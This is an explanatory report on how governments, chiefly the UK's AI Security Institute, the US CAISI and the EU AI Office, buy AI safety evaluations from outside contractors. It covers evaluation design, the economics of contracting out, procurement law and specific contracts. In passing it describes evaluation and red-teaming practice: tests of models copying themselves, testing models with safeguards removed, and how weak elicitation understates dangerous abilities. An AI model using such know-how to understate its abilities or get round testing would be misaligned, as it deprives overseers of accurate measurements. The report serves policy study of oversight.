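# How governments buy AI safety evaluations from outside contractors

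## What a government buys when it pays for an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation consists of one or more tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and a method for scoring them. Companies that make AI models evaluate their own products, but governments want measurements that don't depend on the seller. Some governments now run evaluations too, and pay outside organisations to do part of the work.

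In October 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government research body renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to administer a fund for such outside work. In the award notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, AISI said the fund was meant to "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its suite, the stock of tests it can run on each new model. Smarter Society's £2.3 million contract covered the fund's administration, while other people were to supply the tests.

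### One evaluation, from specification to score

Suppose a consumer-protection ministry wants to know whether an AI model can book flights for people. This example and its numbers are invented.

Somebody first has to write a specification that states which ability to test, who would be using the model, and what result would change a decision. The ministry decides to test whether the model, with a web browser and no human help, can book the cheapest flight that meets every condition the traveller named. If the model succeeds about as often as an office assistant, the ministry will start drafting rules for automated bookings. The AI Security Institute does the same for more serious risks. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff start from a particular route to harm, work out which abilities matter along it, and aim to decide in advance which scores would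 cross a threshold.

The evaluator, the outside organisation doing the work, next writes forty tasks. Each task is one item in the evaluation and consists of a problem, an environment in which the model works on it, and a scoring rule. One problem might read "Leeds to Lisbon on 4 May, arriving before three, one checked bag, under £200". The environment is a mock airline website with a fixed timetable and pretend payments, so that every model is tested on the same fares and none books a real seat.

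A model by itself produces text and cannot click on anything. The evaluator therefore wraps it in an agent scaffold, software that gives the model tools (open a page, click, type), a prompting procedure, and a way to recover from errors. The scaffold affects the score a great deal, and a strong model in a poor scaffold will look weak. So the evaluator spends time improving the prompts and tools, which the field calls elicitation. It does this on ten of the forty tasks and reserves the other thirty for scoring, because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the score.

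After each run, a short script checks the mock airline's booking table. The model scores one point if it booked the right flight for the right passenger with the bag included, and zero otherwise. The evaluator can also give part marks for finding the eligible flights or filling in the passenger form. AISI favours this sort of partial credit because it shows how close a failing model is to succeeding. If the task also requires a note to the traveller explaining the choice, a simple script can't mark it, so a second language model usually grades the note against a rubric that experts wrote. The experts then mark a sample themselves to check whether the automatic grader's marks match theirs.

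Finally, the evaluator needs a human comparison group, because the AI's score means very little without one. It recruits twelve office workers and gives them the same tasks on the same website, with half an hour for each task. The human score can depend on how long people have, whether they can search the internet, whether they have a reason to try hard, and how much they already know about booking travel.

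The model attempts each of the thirty test tasks five times, because it can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next. It succeeds in 96 of the 150 attempts, or 64 per cent. The office workers reach 87 per cent.

If all 150 runs were independent, the score of 64 would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 points either way. But five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the evaluation would in effect have only 30 independent observations, and the margin would grow to about 17 points. The model still looks worse than the office workers, whose score has its own margin of error, but the ministry could not safely conclude that a rival model scoring 72 was better.

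The scoring rule would also give full marks to an agent that bought two wrong tickets, cancelled them and then bought the right one. If the ministry cares about such mistakes, it has to pay for a better rule or for people to read the records of the runs.

The AI Security Institute's cyber tests are often "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to find a string of text somewhere in a target computer system and a script checks the answer. The institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, partly because they don't mirror how people really use the models.

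### Four things the money can buy

A public buyer, the government body that pays for the work and uses the results, can buy all or part of this. It has roughly four options, which differ greatly in what it has once the contract ends.

A government can buy a test to own and run itself. The evaluator hands over the tasks, the code for the environment, the scoring rules, the human results and enough documentation for someone else to run the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework it built, so a test in that format can go straight into its suite. *Our Research Agenda*, published by AISI, reports that its cyber team had more than 80 automated evaluations and that another team had built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. The advantage of owning a test is that the buyer can run it on each new model and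 track the trend, paying the evaluator again only for repairs.

The contract's terms on ownership and secrecy determine who else can use the test. An evaluator that keeps the rights could sell the same test to an AI company. If the tasks become public, they can end up in the data companies use to train their models, and later scores then partly measure memorization. However, secrecy prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the test.

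The 2024 notice seems mostly to be a plan to buy tests that AISI would own, since AISI wanted more tests in its suite. But the number of tests is a weak target. A contractor could add thirty flight-booking tasks that differ only in the airport, and the ministry would learn almost nothing from them.

Alternatively, the evaluator keeps its test, runs it on a named model and delivers a report. This suits work that is hard to package, especially expert red teaming, in which specialists spend days trying to get a model to help with, say, a particular crime. The buyer can circulate the report as far as the contract and any promises to the AI company allow. It usually cannot repeat the work, and the report soon goes out of date because each new model needs a new run and a new payment. Timing can also determine which option the buyer chooses. AISI plans for quick automated checks to take a few days,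 or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting, and for the deepest manual testing to take several weeks. A company about to release a model may not allow that much time.

A study with human participants measures whether the model makes people better at something, which neither of those purchases does. One group works with the AI model and another with, for example, only internet search, and the difference between their results is the "uplift". In the flight example, the ministry would compare travellers who have the assistant with travellers who don't. The evaluator delivers a study design, the data and an analysis, though the participants' consent may restrict who can see the raw data. Strictly, the finding applies only to the model, people and tasks studied, but it can still be useful for longer than a report on a single test run. The AI Security Institute uses human studies to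 judge what level of ability should cause concern, and can then track that level with cheaper automated tests. It also finds such studies too slow and demanding to run in every field.

Governments also pay for open-ended research on methods. AISI's list of unsolved problems includes whether quick automated tests predict what expensive ones would find, and whether evaluators can do most of their testing on an earlier version of a model and trust the results for the version that the company releases. The buyer receives papers, code and sometimes evidence that an idea doesn't work. If the researchers publish, everyone can use the results, including other governments and the AI companies. Deciding when to pay is harder for research than for a test that the buyer will own, because an acceptance test, a check that the delivery must pass before the buyer pays, requires a description of what counts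 as good work, and nobody can fully describe a good research answer beforehand.

### Who pays whom

In the UK arrangement, AISI was the public buyer and paid a fund administrator, Smarter Society. A fund administrator handles applications and agreements on the buyer's behalf and passes the buyer's payments on to the evaluators. A buyer with only two or three evaluators could drop the administrator and pay them directly.

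The company that develops the model is not part of this chain of payments, but it strongly affects what the money achieves. Anyone can test a released model through the service that customers use, but testing it before release or without its safeguards requires the developer's cooperation. The AI Security Institute wants a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to train it further, and regular conversations with the developer's own testers. It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the test sessions, because the logs would reveal the test.

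American practice is similar. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with reduced or missing safeguards. A contract with an evaluator does not secure such access, so a government could pay for an excellent test and have no suitable model to run it on.

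AI developers can also pay for evaluations themselves. After a White House meeting in December 2026 on a voluntary safety accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such an auditor may run tests very similar to those a government pays for, but it works for the company it is testing.

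### The vocabulary of public purchasing

Governments generally have to let suppliers compete for contracts above a certain value, and running a full competition for a small test would take longer than writing the test. Most of the procurement terms in this field describe ways to hold the full competition once instead of repeating it for every test.

In a framework agreement, the buyer agrees terms with a group of suppliers and later awards individual contracts to members of that group. A supplier that did not join at the start usually has to wait for the next agreement. A dynamic purchasing system is a list of approved suppliers that new ones can join at any time, which is useful in a field where a good evaluator may have existed for only a year. An individual contract under either arrangement is called a call-off.

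A direct award is a contract that the buyer gives to one supplier without competition. Smarter Society's contract was a call-off from a dynamic purchasing system. Contracts Finder's standard explanation of that label covers both a mini-competition among listed suppliers and a direct purchase from one of them, so the label alone doesn't show whether other suppliers competed for the job.

A bounty is a payment that the buyer makes only if submitted work meets published criteria. The ministry could publish its format for flight-booking tasks and pay a fixed sum for each submitted task that passes. The people writing the tasks would then bear the risk of failure, and some of them will not be paid for their work.

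### The public buyers in late 2026

The three most important public buyers need evaluations for different reasons. AISI wants to keep ministers, security agencies and allied governments informed about what the strongest models can do, to turn its findings into shared standards, and to show developers where their safeguards fail. CAISI leads unclassified testing for national security risks, with a focus on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (the centre's new name), it also compares American models with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' models for back doors. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024 and needs evidence for enforcement. The Act lets it evaluate a model when a company's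 documents don't settle whether it complies, and to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this, and it has put out a six-part tender for technical help. Its evaluations may have to withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers, which is a harder standard than a briefing for ministers has to meet.

In July 2026 Britain's Prime Minister moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office and split up the department that had bought Smarter Society's services (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In October ministers confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Later that month, on 24 October, the government announced a further £120 million for AISI's testing, research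 and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

The American buyer is in a much weaker position. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. The latest change was presumably due to the presidential order covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent leader in November. It also describes a halt to the centre's published research and an informal request that its officials report to a White House office. The halt may not cover everything, since NIST lists guidance that the centre issued under its new name on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

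Developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 requires agencies to design a framework in which developers may offer the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. A bill from 10 November would make reviews compulsory, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a scheme in which developers would give that early access to the National Security Agency. If Congress passed the bill, CAISI might no longer be the main American customer for tests of unreleased models.

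## Deciding what to contract out and what to keep in government

A public buyer could hire enough staff to do all its own testing, or contract out the whole job and keep a few officials to read the reports. Economists call this choice the make-or-buy decision. In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that buying has costs too, because the buyer has to find a supplier, agree terms, check the work and sometimes argue about what the terms meant. Oliver Williamson later explained that these transaction costs are high when nobody can describe the work well beforehand, and when the supplier learns things that are useful only to this one buyer, because the buyer then can't easily replace it.

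Both conditions hold for AI evaluations, but much more for some parts than for others. So it probably makes more sense to split an evaluation between government and contractors than to give all of it to either one.

### Why a contractor may cut the wrong costs

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made the standard argument about quality in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), which uses prisons as its main example. A contract can state how many beds a prison must have, but not everything about how guards should treat prisoners. The prison's manager can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality somewhat, or on improving quality. The contract can't include ideas for doing either, because nobody has thought of them yet when it is signed.

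Suppose a manager puts effort *e*, measured in pounds, into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* pounds and does *b(e)* pounds' worth of damage. Society wants the manager to continue until one more pound of effort saves one pound net of the damage, or *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A private contractor can make cuts without permission and keeps the whole saving, so it continues until *c′(e) = 1*. It cuts too much because it ignores the damage. A government employee needs permission for any change and gets only part of the gain, so he cuts too little.

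A contractor that wants to improve quality has to ask the government for more money. In the model, the two split the gain evenly, so the contractor puts less effort into improvements than it should. A government employee usually puts in even less, because the government can often use his idea without him. Contracting out therefore looks good when new ideas matter a lot, or when the contract or competition can prevent harmful cuts, but bad when the harmful cuts are large and hard to see.

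Contractors running AI evaluations have a strong temptation to make this kind of cut. Suppose the consumer-protection ministry from the flight-booking example pays a fixed price for forty tasks and a score. The contractor spends two weeks improving the agent scaffold when six would have been better. This saves the contractor £20,000, but the model scores 64 per cent instead of 75. The ministry sees only the 64 and has nothing to compare it with. When an evaluation tests for a dangerous ability, skimping on elicitation also errs in the worse direction, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

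The same problem arises with computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing in which AISI argued that developers and policymakers risk underestimating a model's cyber abilities if they test it cheaply. A contractor that pays for computing out of a fixed fee has a reason to stop the runs early. The buyer can easily solve this by stating the computing budget in the contract and paying for it separately, but I know of no equally easy way to require a contractor to try hard.

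A contractor that hopes for another contract next year will skimp less, but only if it thinks the buyer would notice.

### What a contract can specify

The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a useful distinction in its own work between the parts of a test it can specify in advance and the parts it can't. Before AISI gets access to a new model, its staff write down and approve as much of the test as they can, a practice they call preregistration. AISI says the document covers the tasks, the human or model baselines, the scoring, the analysis and even the sort of headline claims to expect. It contains only guidelines for elicitation, since the final prompts, tool set-up and settings have to wait until staff have the model.

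A contract can cover roughly what preregistration covers. The ministry can fix the number and format of its flight-booking tasks, the scoring script, the size of the human group and the number of attempts. Another engineer could check most of this fairly quickly. The ministry can't usefully specify that the tasks differ from one another in interesting ways, or that the office workers in the human group try hard. It can pay for thirty days of elicitation, but that doesn't guarantee that the engineer doing the work is skilled or interested in it.

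The choice of what to test is even harder to put in a contract, because it has to be made before the contract is written. Somebody has to decide that automated bookings are the concern, and that the threshold is matching an office assistant. If the ministry gets this wrong, a contractor can deliver exactly what the ministry asked for and the result will still be useless.

As a rough rule, building environments, writing scoring code and recruiting human participants are good candidates for contracting out. The government should choose the risks and thresholds itself, and make the final judgement on what a result means. Elicitation and expert red teaming fall in between, and whether to contract them out depends on more practical matters.

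### Pay, hiring and specialist knowledge

Pay is the most obvious reason to contract out evaluations. AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, the top salary reaches that maximum only with a "technical allowance" of £70,395 on top of £74,605 in base pay. Contractors aren't bound by this ceiling, because the government agrees a price for the work and the supplier decides what to pay its staff. Some researchers still accept the lower salary because they want a few years inside government, with early access to models and a chance to advise ministers, which few contractors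 can offer.

Hiring is also slow. Applicants for the August job faced four interviews, a take-home test and then security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in the UK for five years. A contractor already has staff, but the government may need to run a competition to choose the contractor, and the contractor's staff also need clearance if they handle secret material. Buying is much faster than hiring only if the government has already agreed terms with suppliers and cleared their staff.

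Breadth of expertise is a better argument for contractors, I think, than either of these.

A test of whether a model helps with voice fraud might need a fraud investigator for three weeks, and the next test might need a virologist or a power-grid engineer. No institute can keep all of them on its payroll, and most wouldn't want to leave their jobs.

### Secrecy and control over priorities

AISI divides its staff into groups that see only the information they need, and it gives each AI company and each pre-release test a code name. With every contractor, another organisation's employees and computers also handle this information, and that organisation may have the developer under test as a client. Some material is too sensitive to share with contractors, such as intelligence about what a particular terrorist group knows how to do.

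The buyer can avoid part of this problem by splitting the work. For example, a contractor can build a realistic copy of a hospital's computer network without learning which attack the government fears. However, a contractor that doesn't know the purpose of a test is more likely to get an important detail wrong.

In-house staff are easier to redirect than contractors. A manager can move employees to a new model the same day, whereas a contractor will reasonably ask who pays for the work it has to drop. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, The New York Times reported.

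However, the ease of redirecting staff is also a weakness, because ministers can do it too. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to AI companies and other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI's staff may have to provide this help on top of their existing testing. A contract at least reserves somebody's time for building new tests, which is slow work and easy to postpone when a minister wants a briefing.

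### The buyer's own experts

A buyer with no experts can't write a good specification or recognise a bad delivery, and has trouble choosing a supplier. When the UK government bought research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities for AISI in 2025, it received 18 bids and gave quality 70 per cent of the marks, price 20 and social value 10, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent until July 2026. Scoring the bids on quality required people who could judge whether the proposed methods were sound, however well the proposals were written.

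Contracting out can slowly destroy the government's ability to judge evaluations. People learn to judge them mostly by building them and seeing them go wrong. If contractors do all the building, the government's junior staff learn contract management instead, and when the senior experts leave, nobody can replace them. The decline is hard to notice because the reports still arrive on time. In the Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model, the contractor can then cut more corners because the buyer can no longer see them.

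The government should build some evaluations itself, even where a contractor would be cheaper, so that its staff stay able to judge contractors' work. How many it needs to build is a guess, but one serious evaluation a year in each field it buys in would probably be enough. A team that only reviews other people's work would probably lose that ability.

### What nine other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), the most direct study of who should test AI models, compares nine existing auditing regimes from other industries. They cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All are American except the regime for online platforms, which is the EU's.

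Public bodies and private auditors can split the work of an audit, which consists of developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mainly checks the auditors.

They derived three steps from this for choosing an auditor. The government first asks how critical the audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. If the audit is critical, the auditor should be a public body or an outsider whom a public body appoints. The government then asks who has, or could build up, the staff, skill and access to do the work efficiently. Private firms become more attractive when there are many audits and none involve sensitive information. Finally,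 the government chooses an auditor based on the answers.

Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially tests that require access to a model's internal workings or to a version equipped with extensive tools. They thought a private market under public oversight might be more efficient for audits of a company's management and security, and for standard tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs.

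The paper considers outsiders suitable even for critical work if the government appoints them. It objects mainly to letting an AI company choose its own auditor. It also suggests framework agreements as a way to bring in outside experts quickly.

The evidence is fairly weak, as the paper partly acknowledges. The paper describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whether the auditing works. If an industry has a bad arrangement for historical reasons, following the method would mean copying it. Some of the measurements are also crude. The paper uses the number of Google News results to measure public concern and the length of technical standards to measure uncertainty about risk.

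The scores don't settle where AI belongs. On a scale from 1 to 3, radio devices and accounting average 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity averages 2.66, while advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous and concentrated the industry turns out to be. A reader who thinks AI is about as risky as financial securities can accept the framework and still prefer private auditors.

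Stein and colleagues also estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU would need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks prove high. They thought that within one to three years, expert red teaming of a single model might take 10 to 100 people for a month, whereas a standard automated benchmark might take one to three people for a week. These are rough guesses from early 2024, but if they are anywhere near right, they favour a mix of in-house staff and contractors, because no government will keep 100 specialists idle between models.

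### The case for private and plural evaluators

Some people would go much further and put private organisations at the centre of the system. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2023 that governments should set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes.

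The economic model supports this view. Evaluation methods are still poor, so new ideas are valuable, and they are what government employees have the least incentive to produce. A private evaluator that invents a better test can sell it to several customers.

Using several evaluators also protects against shared mistakes. If AISI has a blind spot in how it prompts models, it will affect all of AISI's results, and adding more civil servants who learned the same method won't uncover it. AISI itself sees great value in having many parties approach the problem from different angles.

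Politics can also affect in-house teams. The American centre stopped publishing research in 2026. Before AISI, Britain's large in-house team, resumed testing in October, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from getting access to frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British contractor would presumably have been blocked too, but an American one might have been able to continue. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also prefer not to learn, or not to publish, that their models are dangerous.

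These are good arguments against having only one evaluator, but weaker arguments for the government to stop doing evaluations itself. Evaluators who all depend on one government's contracts are less diverse than they look, and those who live on developers' fees depend on the companies whose models they test. Weapons-related tests also have few possible customers, and much of the method is secret, so a competitive market for them is hard to imagine. The case for private evaluators is strongest for research on methods and for standard tests of released models.

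### How AISI combines the two

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built its core tests itself. Its report *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* puts the work at "thousands of hours"; 5,000 hours is only about a year's work for three people. AISI tested 16 models in that first year. According to DSIT, by the spring of 2026 it had tested more than 30 and had more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees", which probably refers to the technical staff alone, because AISI lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately.

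DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations". Inflation reduces the value of a flat sum over four years. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the extra £120 million. If that money covered the three years from 2027/28, AISI would have £100 million a year instead of £60 million.

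Even if AISI had 150 technical staff at a full cost of £150,000 each, they would take up £22.5 million, about a third of its 2025/26 budget. The rest has to cover computing, other employees, grants and contracted work, but AISI could still afford to contract out much more than it does if its experts had time to specify and check the work.

Besides the fund that Smarter Society administered and the 2025 contract for cyber and autonomy research, AISI has offered a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds and invited outside researchers to collaborate. It also supports work on open problems through a grant programme, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. This is close to the division that the economics suggests, with outsiders adding tests and ideas to a core that AISI's own staff understand. The 2025 contract is a partial exception,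 because DSIT described it as support for both research and evaluations, and that description does not specify how much judgement the contractor exercises.

### Depending on a few suppliers

That contract went to the UK arm of Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research organisation, and was worth £5 million. In February 2024, the American parent had already received £155,011.76, without competition, for writing suites of tasks. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) explains that only Rethink Priorities could supply the service, "owing to technical reasons".

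Rethink Priorities, which had early experience of the work, later won a contract about 32 times as large as its earlier one. The later contract attracted 18 bidders, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms, so by 2025 many organisations at least believed they could do the job. The records don't show how good the other 17 bids were, or whether the earlier work gave Rethink Priorities an advantage and, if so, whether that was simply because it had become good at the work. DSIT initially estimated the contract at £2.5 million, and the award notice doesn't explain why the final value was double that.

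Williamson's point about transaction costs is more relevant here than favouritism. Many suppliers may compete for the first contract, but the winner then learns the buyer's preferences, gets security clearances for its staff and writes code that nobody else knows well. This gives it an advantage over other bidders when the contract ends. It can raise its price or let quality slip a little, and switching will still look more trouble than it's worth.

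A buyer can limit its dependence on a supplier by insisting on a common format, owning the code and documentation, and having its own staff or a second supplier run some of the tests without the first supplier's help. Splitting the work between two suppliers costs more because the buyer has to manage both, but it lets the buyer compare their work. The number of bidders for the next contract would be a better sign of dependence than the size of the last one.

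### Comparing the costs

Suppose a government wants a steady supply of tested tasks, each with a human comparison. The pay and pension rates in this example come from AISI's August 2026 advertisement, and the other figures are assumptions.

An in-house team has a lead on £130,000 and three builders on £110,000 each, which comes to £460,000 in pay. The employer adds a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of base pay, about £75,000, and National Insurance at 15 per cent of each person's pay above £5,000, about £66,000. With another £100,000 for computing, equipment and recruitment, the team costs roughly £700,000 a year. Each builder finishes 30 tasks a year, so the team can produce up to 90 tasks a year.

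If the government buys the tasks, it still needs one expert, on the same salary as the builders, to specify and check them, at a full cost of £144,000. Lawyers and contract managers cost another £56,000, for a total fixed cost of £200,000. The government also pays £7,000 for each task that passes its checks. Buying *n* tasks therefore costs £200,000 + £7,000*n*, which is less than the in-house team's £700,000 only for fewer than about 71 tasks.

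| Tasks a year | In-house team | Buying at £5,000 each | Buying at £7,000 each | Buying at £10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £700,000 | £350,000 | £410,000 | £500,000 |
| 60 | £700,000 | £500,000 | £620,000 | £800,000 |
| 90 | £700,000 | £650,000 | £830,000 | £1,100,000 |

The choice between contracting out and keeping the work in government changes at 50 tasks if each costs £10,000, but at £5,000 it would change only at 100 tasks, which is more than the team can produce. The actual price is hard to determine because the notice for Rethink Priorities' first award doesn't give the number of tasks. The award would have bought 22 tasks at £7,000 each.

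The builders' speed matters even more than the price. If each builder finished 20 tasks a year instead of 30, the team could produce only 60, and buying those 60 at £7,000 each would be cheaper than building them. A team that stops building for two months whenever a new model arrives could easily slow down that much. But it would spend those months testing the new model, which the government would otherwise have to pay someone else to do.

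## Choosing the legal route and selecting suppliers

Procurement law requires a government to advertise most large contracts, judge bidders by published criteria, and give losing bidders a chance to object. These rules are justified because officials spend other people's money and may prefer suppliers they know. But following them takes time, and AI companies release new models every few months.

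Between February 2024 and October 2025, AISI used or planned nearly every available route: direct award, open tender, call-off, framework agreement, grant and bounty. Its purchases are therefore useful for comparing the routes, although the comparison is messy because AISI bought different things each time.

### What British law allows

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025 and replaced regulations from 2015. The old regulations still govern purchases that began before that date, including call-offs from purchasing systems that already existed, so most of the AISI contracts described below fall under them.

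A central government department must follow the full rules when a service contract is worth more than about £135,000, including VAT. In an open competition, it must normally give suppliers at least 25 days to bid, even if it puts all the documents online at the start. After announcing the winner, it usually waits eight working days before signing, which is called the standstill period. If a losing bidder sues during this period, the department is automatically barred from signing.

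The Act exempts a contract for research and development services if the work is meant to benefit the public and the contract doesn't also supply goods or building works. The exemption covers fundamental research, applied research and experimental development. The 2015 regulations applied to a research contract only if the buyer paid the whole cost and kept all the benefits for its own use. Under those rules, AISI needed to hold a competition for a secret test suite or have a reason not to, but a study it meant to publish could fall outside the regulations.

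The new wording leaves more room for argument about what counts as research. A study of whether cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones is clearly research. Writing forty more flight-booking tasks in a format the ministry already uses looks more like ordinary software work, even if researchers do it. Most contracts for new evaluations are somewhere in between. A cautious department would probably hold a competition anyway, since a rival supplier could challenge its reading of the exemption.

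The Act also permits direct awards for contracts that are not exempt. A department can choose one supplier for a prototype or other novel service that it wants for research or development. It can do the same if only one supplier has the technical ability and there is no reasonable alternative. In both cases it normally has to publish a transparency notice before awarding the contract, so that competitors find out in time to act.

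### AISI's purchases from 2024 to 2025

AISI's first purchase of tasks from Rethink Priorities, the £155,012 direct award of February 2024, relied on the old version of the single-supplier rule. That rule applied only if no reasonable substitute existed and the buyer hadn't artificially narrowed its requirements. DSIT cited "technical reasons" without explaining them. The notice is also slightly inconsistent, because the ticked box is for purchases outside the regulations but the notice cites an exception within them.

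The claim that only Rethink Priorities could do the work is hard to assess. Few organisations had built tasks for AI agents by then, but METR, an American non-profit, had. The justification depends on which tasks AISI wanted, and the notice describes them only as "suites of tasks". I think a direct award was sensible for a small, early contract, although a paragraph of explanation would have taken very little effort.

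By August 2024 AISI was willing to let anyone compete. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids for a one-year, £950,000 contract to help develop tests of what models know about dangerous chemistry and biology. The supplier would help calibrate automatic graders, support a human uplift study and work on "compliance evaluations", which presumably measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Suppliers had 31 days to bid, and their offers had to remain valid for another three months, apparently so that DSIT could take until December to decide, which is a long time in this field.

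A call-off was much faster. Bidding for Smarter Society's contract closed on 9 October 2024 and the contract started twelve days later, on 21 October, according to DSIT (2025). Those twelve days exclude the time already spent setting up the purchasing system and admitting suppliers to it. The notice's publication date is 9 October 2025, a year after the bids were due.

AISI then tried a more flexible kind of contract. DSIT (2025) awarded the consultancy Frontier Economics a two-year contract worth £3 million through a two-stage competition, in which the buyer first selects suitable suppliers and then invites only those to bid. The final deadline was 13 December 2024, DSIT chose the winner on 24 December, and work began on 13 January 2025.

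AISI orders each project under the Frontier contract through a statement of work, a short document that sets out the outcome it wants, rather than listing two years of research in advance. This is a good way to direct a contractor when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. However, each new statement of work goes to the same company without competition, so AISI has to negotiate every price with a supplier that knows it has already won. DSIT also marked the contract as unsuitable for small firms, which is unfortunate because many specialists in the field work for small organisations.

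A framework agreement could have given AISI this flexibility with several suppliers. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) proposed one in January, worth £19.5 million over three years. It would have covered model testing, writing code and human studies in nine areas, including cyber misuse, persuasion, criminology and autonomous systems. AISI also wanted firms that could supply survey participants. DSIT met suppliers in February and expected to publish the tender on 1 May 2025.

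AISI probably never set up the framework. The January notice said that DSIT was not obliged to go ahead, and no tender or award notice seems to have followed. That July, AISI used another route for its largest known purchase. The framework may have survived under another name, or DSIT may have decided that the existing purchasing systems were good enough.

AISI continued to look for suppliers. According to DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025), AISI invited firms to east London in March to meet its research teams. It wanted people who could build evaluations, run human studies, construct simulated networks for cyber tests, or improve elicitation, including by training models further. It also invited researchers working on safeguards and other ways to reduce risk. AISI allocated the limited tickets by expertise, but attendance did not put anyone on an approved list. Events like this are cheap,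 and they are useful because buyers in a new field often don't know who could do the work.

That July purchase was the £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities' UK arm. DSIT recorded it as a call-off from RM6200, a dynamic purchasing system for AI services that the government's central purchasing agency runs for the whole public sector. Because the system predates the Procurement Act, DSIT could still buy under the old rules more than four months after the Act took effect. These older systems have to close by February 2029, and the Act replaces them with dynamic markets.

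With 18 bidders, this call-off was more competitive than many open tenders, and a specialist who heard about it in time could still have joined the list. AISI gave up very little competition by using the list, and it didn't have to tender for its own framework first.

Direct awards also continued, but the new Act made them slower. In *Delivery of the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report* (2025), a transparency notice from 23 April 2025, DSIT announced that it needed an outside organisation to hire and pay the report's experts. On 19 May it awarded the £720,000 contract to Mila, a Montreal research institute that had worked on the earlier editions. The standstill lasted until 29 May, according to DSIT, so the purchase took 36 days even without competition. In October 2025, DSIT made a smaller direct award of £63,543 to the French non-profit SaferAI to review AISI's methods of assessing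 risk, according to Find a Tender, the government's website for larger contracts. DSIT again cited technical reasons for the absence of competition.

AISI also gives grants through its Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and accepted applications from March to August 2025 (DSIT, 2025). A grant supports a project its researchers proposed, so procurement law mostly doesn't apply, but AISI has less control over their work.

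### The European tender in six lots

The European Commission buys under the EU's Financial Regulation, which the EU last rewrote in September 2024. An EU body can invite a handful of firms to bid instead of running the full procedure if the contract is below a threshold, which was €143,000 in 2025 and fell to €140,000 in January 2026. The *Annual list of contracts awarded* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports contracts between €15,000 and €143,000 in a simple table. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights gave suppliers just two weeks to respond to a call for background research on AI (FRA, 2025).

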